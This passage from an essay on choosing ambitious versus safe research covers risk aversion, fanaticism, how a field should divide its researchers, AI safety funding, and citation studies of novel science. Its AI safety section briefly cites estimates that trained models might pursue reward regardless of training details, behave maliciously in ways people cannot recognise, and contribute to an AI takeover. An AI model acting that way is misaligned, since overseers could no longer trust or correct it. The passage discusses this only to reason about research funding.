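So far the calculation has treated the rest of the world as certain. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) shows how much this assumption matters. The article considers donors who want only to do the most good, and begins with whether they should split their money between charities. Suppose $100 given to either of two charities is equally likely to do 1 or 2 units of good, independently of how the other charity does. Giving $200 to one charity has an expected value of 3, as does giving $100 to each. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², splitting is slightly better, at about 2.6 against 2.5, because two charities are less likely to both do badly than one is to do badly on its own. However, if everyone else already supports the first charity, a cautious donor should give everything to the second.

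Buchak then compares three programmes with the same expected value. The first is almost certain to produce a small benefit. The second, like insurance, slightly reduces the chance of an already unlikely catastrophe. The third, like a lottery ticket, slightly raises the chance of something wonderful. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world goes should prefer the insurance to the steady benefit, and the steady benefit to the lottery ticket. So risk aversion doesn't by itself favour the programme most likely to achieve something.

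This can reverse the researcher's choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would make the world 100 units worse, and the ambitious plan would cut that chance to 5%. The plan's expected value is still 5.0, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*², it improves the REU of the world by 9.25, while the modest plan improves it by about 3.6. Now suppose disaster is likely, and the ambitious plan would cut its chance from 80% to 75%. Escaping disaster is then the lucky outcome, so the ambitious plan's gain falls to 2.25, while the modest plan still offers about 3.7. Two equally cautious researchers could therefore disagree about an ambitious project to prevent a catastrophe because they disagree about how likely the catastrophe is.

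#### Unknown odds

The researcher may also object to the ambitious plan because she doesn't know its odds. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles with known probabilities. For example, many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and they have the same preference when betting on black.

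One way to model this is to take a weighted average of the plan's expected values under the most favourable and least favourable reasonable probabilities. Suppose the ambitious plan has a prize of 100 units, and the researcher can say only that its chance of success lies between 1% and 9%. Its expected value then lies between 1 and 9. If she gives the favourable figure a weight of one quarter, the plan is worth 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.0, which is less than the modest plan's 4.0. She would need to give the favourable figure a weight of at least three eighths to choose the ambitious plan.

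In Buchak's comparison, ambiguity aversion favours the steady benefit over both the insurance and the lottery ticket if the effects of those two are equally uncertain. It is therefore a better reason than risk aversion for the common feeling that one should back proven work. The researcher still has to justify her range of probabilities and the weight she gives to the favourable end of that range.

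### Wanting one's own contribution to be safe

A researcher who calls herself risk-averse may mean that she wants to be sure of making a difference herself. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this difference-making risk aversion and distinguish it from aversion to risk in how the world goes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Greaves applies the distinction to preventing human extinction. The chance that one person's work decides the outcome is minuscule, so someone who wants to be sure of having an effect should work on something else. That reasoning fails for someone averse to risk in the fate of humanity.

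Greaves and colleagues show with an example how the desire to make a difference can lead to a result that is certain to be worse. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe or a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives but does harm equivalent to half a life, so its net benefit is 1.5 lives. The risky option saves four lives or none, with equal chances, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. This could happen in research if Rio and Renzo tested rival explanations of a disease, one of which must be right.

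With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the risky option is worth only 1.0 to someone who considers only her own contribution. Rio and Renzo therefore both choose the safe option, for a total benefit of 3, although the total would certainly have been 4 if both had taken the risk. If they were averse to risk in the total, they could agree to take the risky options together. But as long as each is averse to risk in his own contribution, each prefers the safe option whatever the other does.

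The preference can also lead to a worse choice when only one person is involved. Suppose that if the researcher does nothing, a fair coin will determine whether the world contains 10 units (heads) or 0 (tails). Option A would raise the total to 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while option B would leave it at 10 on heads and raise it to 22 on tails. Both options offer an even chance of 10 units, but the other possible total is 20 under A and 22 under B. B is therefore better for the world, because it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level and more likely to reach some levels. Decision theorists say that B stochastically dominates A. Yet A adds 10 units for certain, while B adds either nothing or 22, so a person sufficiently averse to risk in her own contribution chooses A. Greaves and colleagues conclude that her motive cannot be pure benevolence.

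A defender of the safer project can admit this and appeal to meaning. Someone who spends her working life on a project that fails may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing, even if the project was a good bet. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable, but they doubt that it is coherent in people who seek meaning through benevolence, if preferring the safer project works against benevolence. Their reply has less force against a researcher who openly wants a visible achievement for herself, as she might want a secure job. She may be entitled to give that some weight, but she can't also claim that the safer project does the most good.

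Others try to fix the preference itself. One proposal in the forum post *Better difference-making views* is to sort outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 22. A then improves the two results by 10 and 10, and B by 10 and 12, so B is preferred. But even with sorting, Rio and Renzo would both still play safe. They could instead consider the difference they make together, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then consist of those two and not everybody, and suspect that this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence.

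### Very small chances of very large prizes

If the ambitious plan had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a prize of more than 4 billion units would still give it a higher expected value than the modest plan. Ranking plans by expected value therefore implies what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the claim that however small the chance of success, some finite prize would make the gamble better than a sure benefit. Wilkinson defends this claim.

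Many people immediately reject fanaticism. The forum post *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends a trillion years of happy life, and otherwise kills you at once. A fanatic should accept gambles like this. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

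Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value, so every trade seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades his chance of getting the extra years is below one in 10²¹, and he dies that night. Anyone who wants to avoid this result must either refuse some trade, however large the next prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

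Buchak's theory does not rule out gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of one in a billion billion, but a prize of about 3.5 billion billion units still makes the gamble better than the modest plan. To rule out the gamble, one has to cap the value of outcomes or ignore very small chances altogether.

Both remedies have strange consequences. If value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people depends on how close the world already is to it. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could not become trivial just because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes have to consider what happened in ancient Egypt, or at least their uncertainty about it, before making a choice that cannot affect it. He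 defends this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against later objections from Russell and Goodsell. He also reports Christian Tarsney's finding that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option. Tarsney thinks this happens in many cases where the long shot's chance of success is one in a billion or more, and probably in some where it is much smaller.

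But accepting fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it makes any chance of an infinite prize, however small, better than every finite benefit. They do not claim that either side avoids its difficulties. Fanaticism is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody has a record of similar projects that would let them tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and confusing the two changes the expected value by a factor of a thousand.

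A 5% project raises none of these problems. If the value of outcomes is capped at a million units, the one-in-a-billion project can be worth at most 0.001 units, but the cap doesn't affect a 5% chance of 100 units. People who ignored 5% chances would also ignore many of the dangers they sensibly insure against. 5% projects also succeed often enough for people to observe the rate. If a hundred researchers each try an independent 5% project, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with about 0.1% if a million researchers each try a one-in-a-billion project.

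However, the 5% has to be the chance of getting the prize, not just of finishing the work. Suppose the researcher has a 5% chance of proving a theorem, but almost all its value comes from a one-in-a-billion chance that the theorem, once proved, will save an enormous future population. The prize would have to be worth 100 billion units for the project to have an expected value of 5.0. She could be right about her chance of proving the theorem and still be relying on fanaticism to justify trying.

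## How many researchers in a field should aim high

How much a researcher adds by choosing a safe project or a long shot usually depends partly on what colleagues with the same choice do. The tenth person on a promising approach may add almost nothing, because the other nine would probably succeed without her, while the first person on a poor approach may add a lot. A field can therefore do badly even when everyone in it works on whatever is most likely to succeed.

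Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, makes the point with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. Kitcher also gives the historical example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s there were apparently rigorous arguments that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had moved. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this minority than without it, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

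### Ten chemists and two methods

Suppose there are ten chemists, and at most one of the two methods can work. The X-ray method has a 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of success if *n* people work on it, and guesswork has a 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance if *n* people work on that. The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances each method would have with unlimited staff, and each extra person halves the remaining gap. Since the methods cannot both work, the field's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two methods' chances.

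If all ten use X-rays, that chance is about 0.60. Moving one of them to guesswork raises it to 0.75, because the tenth person on X-rays was adding only 0.0006 and the first person on guesswork adds 0.15. The best the field can do is about 0.87, with either six on X-rays and four on guesswork or five on each. Kitcher gives a general solution for return functions of this shape. The best number of people on the better method is

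*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

where *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the ceilings, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Here *k* is ln 2 and *n* comes to 5.5, which is why five and six do equally well.

Guesswork in this example is a long shot at the same prize, but the calculation can also include an ambitious goal's larger prize. If guesswork had at most a 5% chance of success, but success would also reveal the structures of related molecules, it might be worth six times as much. Then 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the same splits would give the highest expected value. But the chance of finding anything would be only about 64% at best.

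The chemists who try guesswork don't have to think it is the better method. Philosophers distinguish believing an idea from pursuing it, or working on it. Kitcher accepts the distinction but denies that it solves the problem by itself. A scientist who wants true beliefs and considers only her own work seems to have as much reason to pursue the theory most likely to be true as to believe it. Pursuing a less likely theory begins to look rational only when she considers what other scientists are doing.

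### When dividing the field stops helping

Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work, mainly to simplify the algebra, and says that similar conclusions hold without this assumption. They do in the example, but the benefit of splitting the field is smaller. If the methods succeed or fail independently, guesswork sometimes succeeds when X-rays would have found the structure anyway, so the best split raises the field's chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.71.

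How quickly a method runs out of useful work for extra people matters more. If each newcomer closes a tenth of the remaining gap instead of half, ten people on X-rays still barely get in one another's way. The best split is then eight and two, which improves the field's chance by less than one percentage point. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up as more join. If a method needs all ten chemists to reach its ceiling, dividing them equally would give a chance of 0.45, and they should all use X-rays.

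Methods can also share an assumption and fail together if it is false. Suppose both methods work only on a pure sample, and there is an even chance that the sample is impure. This halves every chance of success in the original example. Dividing the chemists between the two methods still helps, but no division can raise the field's chance of success above 0.45.

| Assumption | All ten on X-rays | Best split (X-rays, guesswork) | Chance with best split |
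|---|---|---|---|
| Only one method can work | 0.60 | 6 and 4, or 5 and 5 | 0.87 |
| Methods succeed independently | 0.60 | 6 and 4 | 0.71 |
| Each newcomer closes a tenth of the gap | 0.39 | 8 and 2 | 0.40 |
| A method needs all ten people | 0.60 | 10 and 0 | 0.60 |
| Both methods need a pure sample | 0.30 | 6 and 4, or 5 and 5 | 0.44 |

If the chemists also had a technique that worked only on impure samples, with a ceiling of 20% on those, its overall ceiling would be 10%, the lowest of the three. Yet the field would do best with three of its ten chemists on that technique, four on X-rays and three on guesswork, which would raise its chance of success from 0.44 to 0.50. A success adds little when another method also works, but this technique succeeds only when the others fail. The number of different approaches in a field is therefore a poor measure of how well it has spread its risks,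 because that also depends on what could make several of them fail at once.

### What researchers do when nobody directs them

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to methods. Real scientists mostly choose for themselves, and he suggests that those with lower motives than the love of truth might divide the work better than those who seek only truth. Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of distributing researchers among projects to benefit society as much as possible.

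Competition for credit could lead the chemists to divide themselves between the two methods. Suppose the discoverer gets all the credit, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all ten use X-rays, each has about a 6% chance of the credit, while a chemist who switched to guesswork would have a 15% chance. One switches, and then two more do. With seven on X-rays and three on guesswork, their individual chances are 8.5% and 8.75% respectively, and nobody can gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 86%, very close to the best possible, although none of the chemists was trying to improve it.

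To make that choice, each chemist has to know how many people use each method. A chemist who knows of only two colleagues, both using X-rays, would expect a 17.5% chance of credit if she joined them and 15% if she tried guesswork. If all ten are in her position, they all use X-rays. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested the effect of such limited knowledge by simulating 500 scientists who could see only colleagues within a certain communication distance. The scientists chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist's reward depended on how much she added to her project's chance of success. At a distance of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone else. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project,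 a severe misallocation for a field of that size, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg report that the division of labour also goes wrong when scientists don't all know the projects' chances of success. There is still a case for dividing the field, but much less reason to hope that competition for credit will do it automatically.

Weisberg and Muldoon had already proposed a different kind of model in 2009. In it, scientists explore a landscape instead of choosing from a fixed list of projects, and they learn its shape only as they explore, according to Weisberg's research page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each location is a possible approach, and the important results are on high ground. O'Connor credits this work with first using such landscapes to argue that innovative scientists help the whole community, and cites Johanna Thoma's 2015 revision of the model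 in support of the same idea. But *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon's original model contains errors and does not establish a reason to divide the work. The best strategy should depend on the shape of the landscape. If good approaches lie close together, a colleague's success is a reason to work nearby, and a scientist who always avoids explored ground will miss the best approaches.

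Another obstacle arises when everyone can use the results of a risky experiment but only the researcher who runs it loses output by doing so. According to O'Connor, the philosophers Kummerfeld and Zollman argued in 2015 that each scientist should then want to leave such experiments to others, which is a free-rider problem. Suppose that testing a new technique reduces a researcher's own output by 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success, in which case it adds 3 units to the output of each of ten researchers, including her. The test's expected benefit is 3 units for the field but only 0.3 for her, so if all ten researchers count only their own output, each will wait for someone else to run it.

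This seems to contradict the argument about credit, where self-interest drew researchers toward the long shot. The two cases differ in who gets the reward. If the researcher who proved the technique also received credit worth at least 7 units to her, the test would be worthwhile for her too. Credit for being first can therefore reduce free-riding, but only if colleagues notice and reward the person who took the risk. If nobody gets credit for negative results, it doesn't encourage researchers to produce them, even when a careful one would save everybody else a year.

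### Which laboratories train the next generation

The share of researchers in a field who take risks can change even if no researcher changes her mind. Successful laboratories place more of their students in jobs, and those students tend to work as they were taught. O'Connor adapted a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath to study how this process affects risky science. Her model has 100 laboratories, each equally likely at the start to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory has an 80% chance of success in each round and earns 1 unit of credit when it succeeds. A risk-taking laboratory succeeds less often but earns between 2 and 20 units for each success, depending on the simulation.

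Risk-taking laboratories also differ in how often they succeed. Each one's success rate is max(0, *cx*² − 0.02), where *x* is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn for that laboratory. O'Connor varied *c* from 0.1 to 0.4. When *c* is 0.2, no laboratory succeeds more than 18% of the time, and nearly a third never succeed.

After each round of research, the computer draws a random sample of laboratories and closes the oldest. It then draws another sample, and the laboratory in it with the most accumulated credit produces a new one of the same type. O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 1,000 rounds in each run.

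Risk-takers often spread even when their average payoff was lower than that of conservatives. With samples of ten, *c* at 0.2 and 10 units for a risky success, the two types did equally well, although risk-takers earned an average of 0.5 units a round and conservatives 0.8. When a risky success was worth nearly 16 units, the averages were equal and risk-takers took over in every run.

The reason is that only the best laboratories in each sample reproduce. With a payoff of 10, the typical risk-taking laboratory earns about 0.3 units a round, but the best earns about 1.8, more than twice as much as any conservative laboratory can expect. Risk-takers took over more often when competition was stronger, with larger samples in which a laboratory had to beat more rivals to reproduce. O'Connor presents this as a challenge to the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that fierce competition for jobs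 makes science more conservative. She adds that he could still be right because young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job, which her model leaves out.

Risk-takers' advantage shrinks when students cannot repeat their adviser's success. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can produce another such model, but Einstein's students probably could not produce another theory of relativity. O'Connor therefore varied the chance that a new risk-taking laboratory inherits its parent's success rate instead of drawing a new one. With a payoff of 7 units, conservatives usually won when inheritance was rare. A brilliant laboratory could still place its students, but they were on average no better than other risk-takers, so its line soon died out. Risk-takers became more common as inheritance increased. With a payoff of 10, however, the two groups were evenly matched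 even though no laboratory inherited a success rate.

O'Connor offers the model to show how a field could become conservative, and doesn't claim that any actual field has. The model also can't be used to work out how much risk a field should take. Students never switch types, so every run eventually ends with only one type, whereas the best outcome in Kitcher's example is a mixture. Laboratories also compete for credit, which may not match the value of their discoveries. A process that spreads risk-taking when its average payoff is lower could leave a field with too many long shots as easily as too few.

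Even when researchers know their field has the wrong mix of approaches, they may find it hard to change. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and concludes that a field has to plan its training and recruitment rather than rely on an invisible hand alone.

### Jobs and money in AI safety

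In the thread he started by thanking people whose ambitious work had failed, Braun also claims that jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambition. He guesses that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety research. The commenter who had criticised mechanistic interpretability agreed about jobs but not about funding. Braun replied that every direction he had in mind already had some funding, and that he did not mean grantmakers could easily fix the problem. Ambitious proposals often lack short-term milestones and come from people without an obvious track record, which he thinks would make them hard to fund in any field.

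Max Nadeau (maxnadeau on LessWrong), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then wrote that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants that his organisation had made over the previous year for ambitious technical work. He counted research by people who want to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, know the LessWrong literature well, and use mathematical methods in the hope of stronger assurances of safety. He wrote this some time between late 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and mid-June 2026. The sum is separate from the $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered in February 2025 for work in 21 research areas, in a call that Jake Mendel, Nadeau and Peter Favaloro announced.

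Nadeau did not think his figure settled the argument, and said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on such work. The figure shows that ambitious safety research can get money, but Braun had not denied that. Whether funding discourages ambition depends on what the same researchers could get for more modest proposals, which a total for one kind of work can't show.

The amounts have since grown considerably. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on "rigorous alignment research". Another $10 million will help the mathematician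 Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. These two grants are more than four times Nadeau's figure, although they may pay for several years of work and some of the money may not meet his criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international programme whose support for alignment research has reached £27 million, with 60 grants in its first round.

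Judging proposals remains difficult even with more money. One commenter in Braun's thread, who had often been around grantmaking but not in the room for these decisions, estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals. Those people tend to have strong opinions and projects of their own that they would rather see funded. Nadeau, who works at Coefficient Giving, writes that it would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without his colleague Mendel, who knows those areas better than he does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

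A large funder is the field's closest equivalent to Kitcher's monarch. It can see who is working on what far better than an individual researcher can, so it should have less of the ignorance that Muldoon and Weisberg simulated. But it can still make the chemists' mistake if it ranks each proposal by its own chance of success. Ten X-ray proposals would then all rank above the first proposal for guesswork. The funder needs to compare what each proposal would add to the work it already supports. And if it relies on a handful of evaluators who share an assumption, its grants may well reflect that assumption.

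Staff numbers give only a rough idea of how crowded an agenda is. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers use simple interpretability tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to explain whole networks. That range is wide, and the names listed include Dario Amodei, who also runs a company. Even a better headcount would not show how quickly extra people stop being useful, which is the most important quantity in Kitcher's formula. If the next researcher on this agenda would add as much as the last one did, sixty people are not too many.

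The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the argument that too few people are aiming high. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The director thinks these methods are likely to fail together, because training might produce models that pursue reward regardless of the details of the training, and people may at some point be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance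 that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would limit the time and effort spent on it.

These guesses come from somebody who is recruiting for the project. Even if they are right, the argument supports only work that could succeed when the usual methods fail, not all ambitious work. The director considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability quite similar to ARC's own approach, so funding both may spread the field's risks less than funding two unrelated long shots.

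The director also acknowledges a serious argument for putting people elsewhere. Existing methods may be good enough in principle, and an AI takeover could still happen because developers apply them badly. In that case newcomers can still do plenty of useful work on the familiar methods, as chemists could with X-rays when each extra chemist closed only a tenth of the gap. The best split in that example left two of the ten chemists on the long shot, and the field gained very little from their work on it.

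## What studies of science show about risky projects

The worked examples so far use made-up chances of success. Measuring real ones would require a list of every project that researchers started, including those that failed. The protein laboratories in Zhuo's study kept such a list, but few scientists do. Most people who study risk in science therefore start with published papers, pick out the ones that look unusual, and count their citations. Their results cover only unusual projects that were published, which may not have been ambitious.

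### New links between chemicals

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, each tagged with at least two chemicals. They counted two chemicals as linked when both appeared in the same article, and sorted the links from 1983 to 2008 by how far they departed from earlier work. A repeat link joins two chemicals that earlier articles had joined. A new link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a jump brings in a chemical that had not appeared before.

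Repeat links made up 85.8% of the total, new links 12.4% and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the ratio of untried to known links between known chemicals rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly concentrate on established knowledge. That may be right, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, so it would have risen sharply even if the number of promising pairs had not.

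The shares also understate how often scientists try something new, because failed attempts are rarely published. Suppose 10 of every 100 projects involve a new chemical, and 20% of those are published, compared with 80% of the rest. Then 2 of the 74 published articles, or 2.7%, would contain a new chemical. Anyone judging by the literature would underestimate how often scientists try new chemicals by a factor of nearly four. Foster and colleagues accept that missing failures probably explain part of the rarity of new work.

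To compare rewards, the study classified whole articles in the same way and averaged the citations for those published between 1983 and 2002. It counted an article with at least one new chemical as a jump and one with only repeat links as a repeat. On average, jumps received 54% more citations than repeats.

| Type of project | Mean citations if published | Publication rate needed to match repeat projects, if 80% of those are published |
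|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New link | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

The last column is a break-even calculation like the one in the five-year example. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should choose a jump only if its chance of publication is at least 65% of a repeat project's, since 8.38/12.90 is 0.65. Foster and colleagues think jumps are unlikely to reach that threshold, and conclude that the extra citations do not make up for the extra risk.

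This conclusion depends on the shares of repeats and jumps that get published, which their data cannot show. If 80% of repeats and 60% of jumps were published, a jump would average 7.7 citations per attempt and a repeat 6.7. If only 40% of jumps were published, a jump would average 5.2. The calculation also ignores time, and a jump that takes twice as long as a repeat would need twice the citations per attempt to be worth choosing. So the study shows that unusual work gets more citations once published, but not whether it was worth attempting for the researchers.

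#### What prize-winners did

Foster and colleagues also looked at 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, and at about 241,000 articles the winners had published in the 30 years before their prizes. These articles contained more jumps than usual, and more new links between closely related chemicals. The differences were small in absolute terms but large relative to the usual shares, which are low. They suggest that scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify because a few of those risks lead to fame.

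A scientist can't work out her own chances from a sample of winners. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists take risks, and that 2% of them win a prize, compared with 1% of the other 900. Risk-takers then make up 10% of the field and 18% of the winners, 2 out of 11. Somebody who studied only winners would see the 18% but miss the 98 risk-takers who won nothing. If abler scientists are more willing to take risks, even the doubled chance might be due to ability rather than risk-taking. Foster and colleagues leave it open whether high achievers take more risks, see further ahead or are luckier.

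New links don't indicate ambition any better than other kinds of novelty do. For example, a 2007 article made a new link by showing that a certain peptide protects neurons against kainic acid, a toxin, but that experiment may have been quite likely to work.

### How novel papers fare over fifteen years

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined some 660,000 research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields and counted citations to them over 15 years. They measured an article's novelty by the new pairs of journals in its reference list, counting a pair as new if no paper since 1980 had cited the two together. Each new pair adds 1 − *s* to the article's novelty score, where *s* measures how similar the two journals are in which other journals are cited alongside them. If papers tend to cite both alongside the same other journals, *s* is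 close to 1 and the new pair adds little.

For example, Peter Klein and his colleagues discovered in 2001 that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. Their article cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, and weighting each by how different its two journals were gave the article a novelty score of 6.89. The article was in the top 1% of its field for novelty and later reached the top 1% for citations. It also prompted many studies of valproic acid as a possible cancer drug.

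About 89% of articles contained no new pair, and Wang and colleagues call an article highly novel only if its score is in the top 1% of its field. They compared these highly novel articles with articles that had no new pairs, allowing for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list. Highly novel articles received about 16% more citations on average, and the estimated dispersion of their citations was 18% higher. Their odds of being in the most-cited tenth of their field rather than the middle 80% were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the least-cited tenth were 15% higher.

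These differences are real but modest. If 10% of comparable articles without new pairs end up in the top tenth, 10% in the bottom tenth and 80% in between, the estimates imply about 11% at each end and 77% in the middle for highly novel articles. The estimate for the bottom tenth is imprecise, and the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anything from 3% to 28%. In the five-year example, by contrast, the ambitious plan fails completely 95% of the time. Either novel research is much less risky than that, or most of the risk comes before publication, where citation counts don't measure it.

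The difference is larger among the most-cited 1% of articles. Highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being in that group, which would raise a 1% chance to just under 1.6%. They also had 26% higher odds of being cited by an article that itself reached the top 1%, even when Wang and colleagues compared articles with equal numbers of citations. Some of the benefit of novel work therefore goes to other people's papers, much as the by-products of a failed project do.

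#### Slow recognition

Highly novel articles take time to become highly cited. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over fewer than three years, these articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year they were clearly more likely to be there, and their lead then grew. Moderately novel articles, which had new pairs but lower scores, took at least nine years to gain a clear lead. The highly novel articles owed their advantage to citations from other fields. Their odds of being in the top 1% by those citations were 95% higher, while citations from their home field gave them no clear advantage even after 15 years.

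This affects the earlier calculation about jumps, because Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years after publication. If articles with new chemicals also gain recognition slowly, their long-run advantage is larger than 54%. If it eventually reached 100%, a jump would be worth choosing as long as its chance of publication were at least 50% of a repeat project's, rather than at least 65%. The two studies measure novelty differently, so the delay found in one may not apply to the other, but assuming that it does is at least as good a guess as assuming that jumps must fail too often to be worthwhile.

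Slow recognition also affects researchers' careers. A young researcher whose employer reviews her record after three years will probably look worse for having done something novel, even if it was a good choice in terms of expected value, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, her papers will not have had time to collect citations. The review in effect sets a deadline for recognition, although the value of the research does not depend on meeting it.

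Wang and colleagues wanted to describe articles by features present from the start, but they counted a new pair of journals only if a later article reused it within three years. Reuse is an early sign of success, so requiring it could remove some of the worst failures from the sample. They report that the results hold without this condition. They did not find the greater dispersion in the social sciences or in the arts and humanities, possibly because the database covers those fields poorly.

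A more basic problem is that citations are a poor measure of value. A useful negative result may attract few citations because its readers move on to something else, while useful software may attract thousands. Wang and colleagues could not measure the quality of articles separately from citations, so they cannot rule out that better scientists write the more novel papers. They argue that quality alone would not explain the pattern, since high quality doesn't account for the slow start and low quality doesn't account for the later success.

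### Whether reviewers penalise unusual proposals

Reviewers might undervalue novel work if its value takes years to become clear. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at an American medical school, reported by Boudreau and three co-authors in 2016, in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Boudreau's team measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

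Reviewers may be right to give unprecedented combinations of topics lower scores, since many have not been tried before because they lead nowhere. To show that reviewers mark them down too much, we would need to know what the rejected proposals would have achieved. A funder could find out by giving grants to a random selection of the proposals its reviewers had rejected and comparing their results with those of the proposals the reviewers had favoured. This would take well over three years.

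Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the previous two years. Novel articles gain citations slowly at first, so an editor who wants a high impact factor has a reason to reject them. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also arise because reviewers are conservative or because researchers don't submit their stranger work to the leading journals. Even in the leading journals, novel articles gained recognition more slowly than others, so the choice of journal cannot fully explain the delay.

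The evidence about other fields is a better reason to doubt reviewers. Highly novel work does no better than ordinary work within its own field, and its extra success comes from readers in other fields. Panels usually consist of specialists in the applicant's own field, so they could undervalue a novel project even if they judged perfectly what it would do for that field.

### Funding that tolerates failure

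In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared American life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports people instead of particular projects, gives them years before it expects results, and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and goals specified in advance, and a scientist whose project fails may well lose the next grant.

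Azoulay and colleagues matched Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, and followed both groups over time. The Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but they also produced more papers that did badly by the standard of their own earlier work. One would expect both increases if the scientists had started to take greater risks. If Hughes had only given them more money, one might expect more successes and fewer failures.

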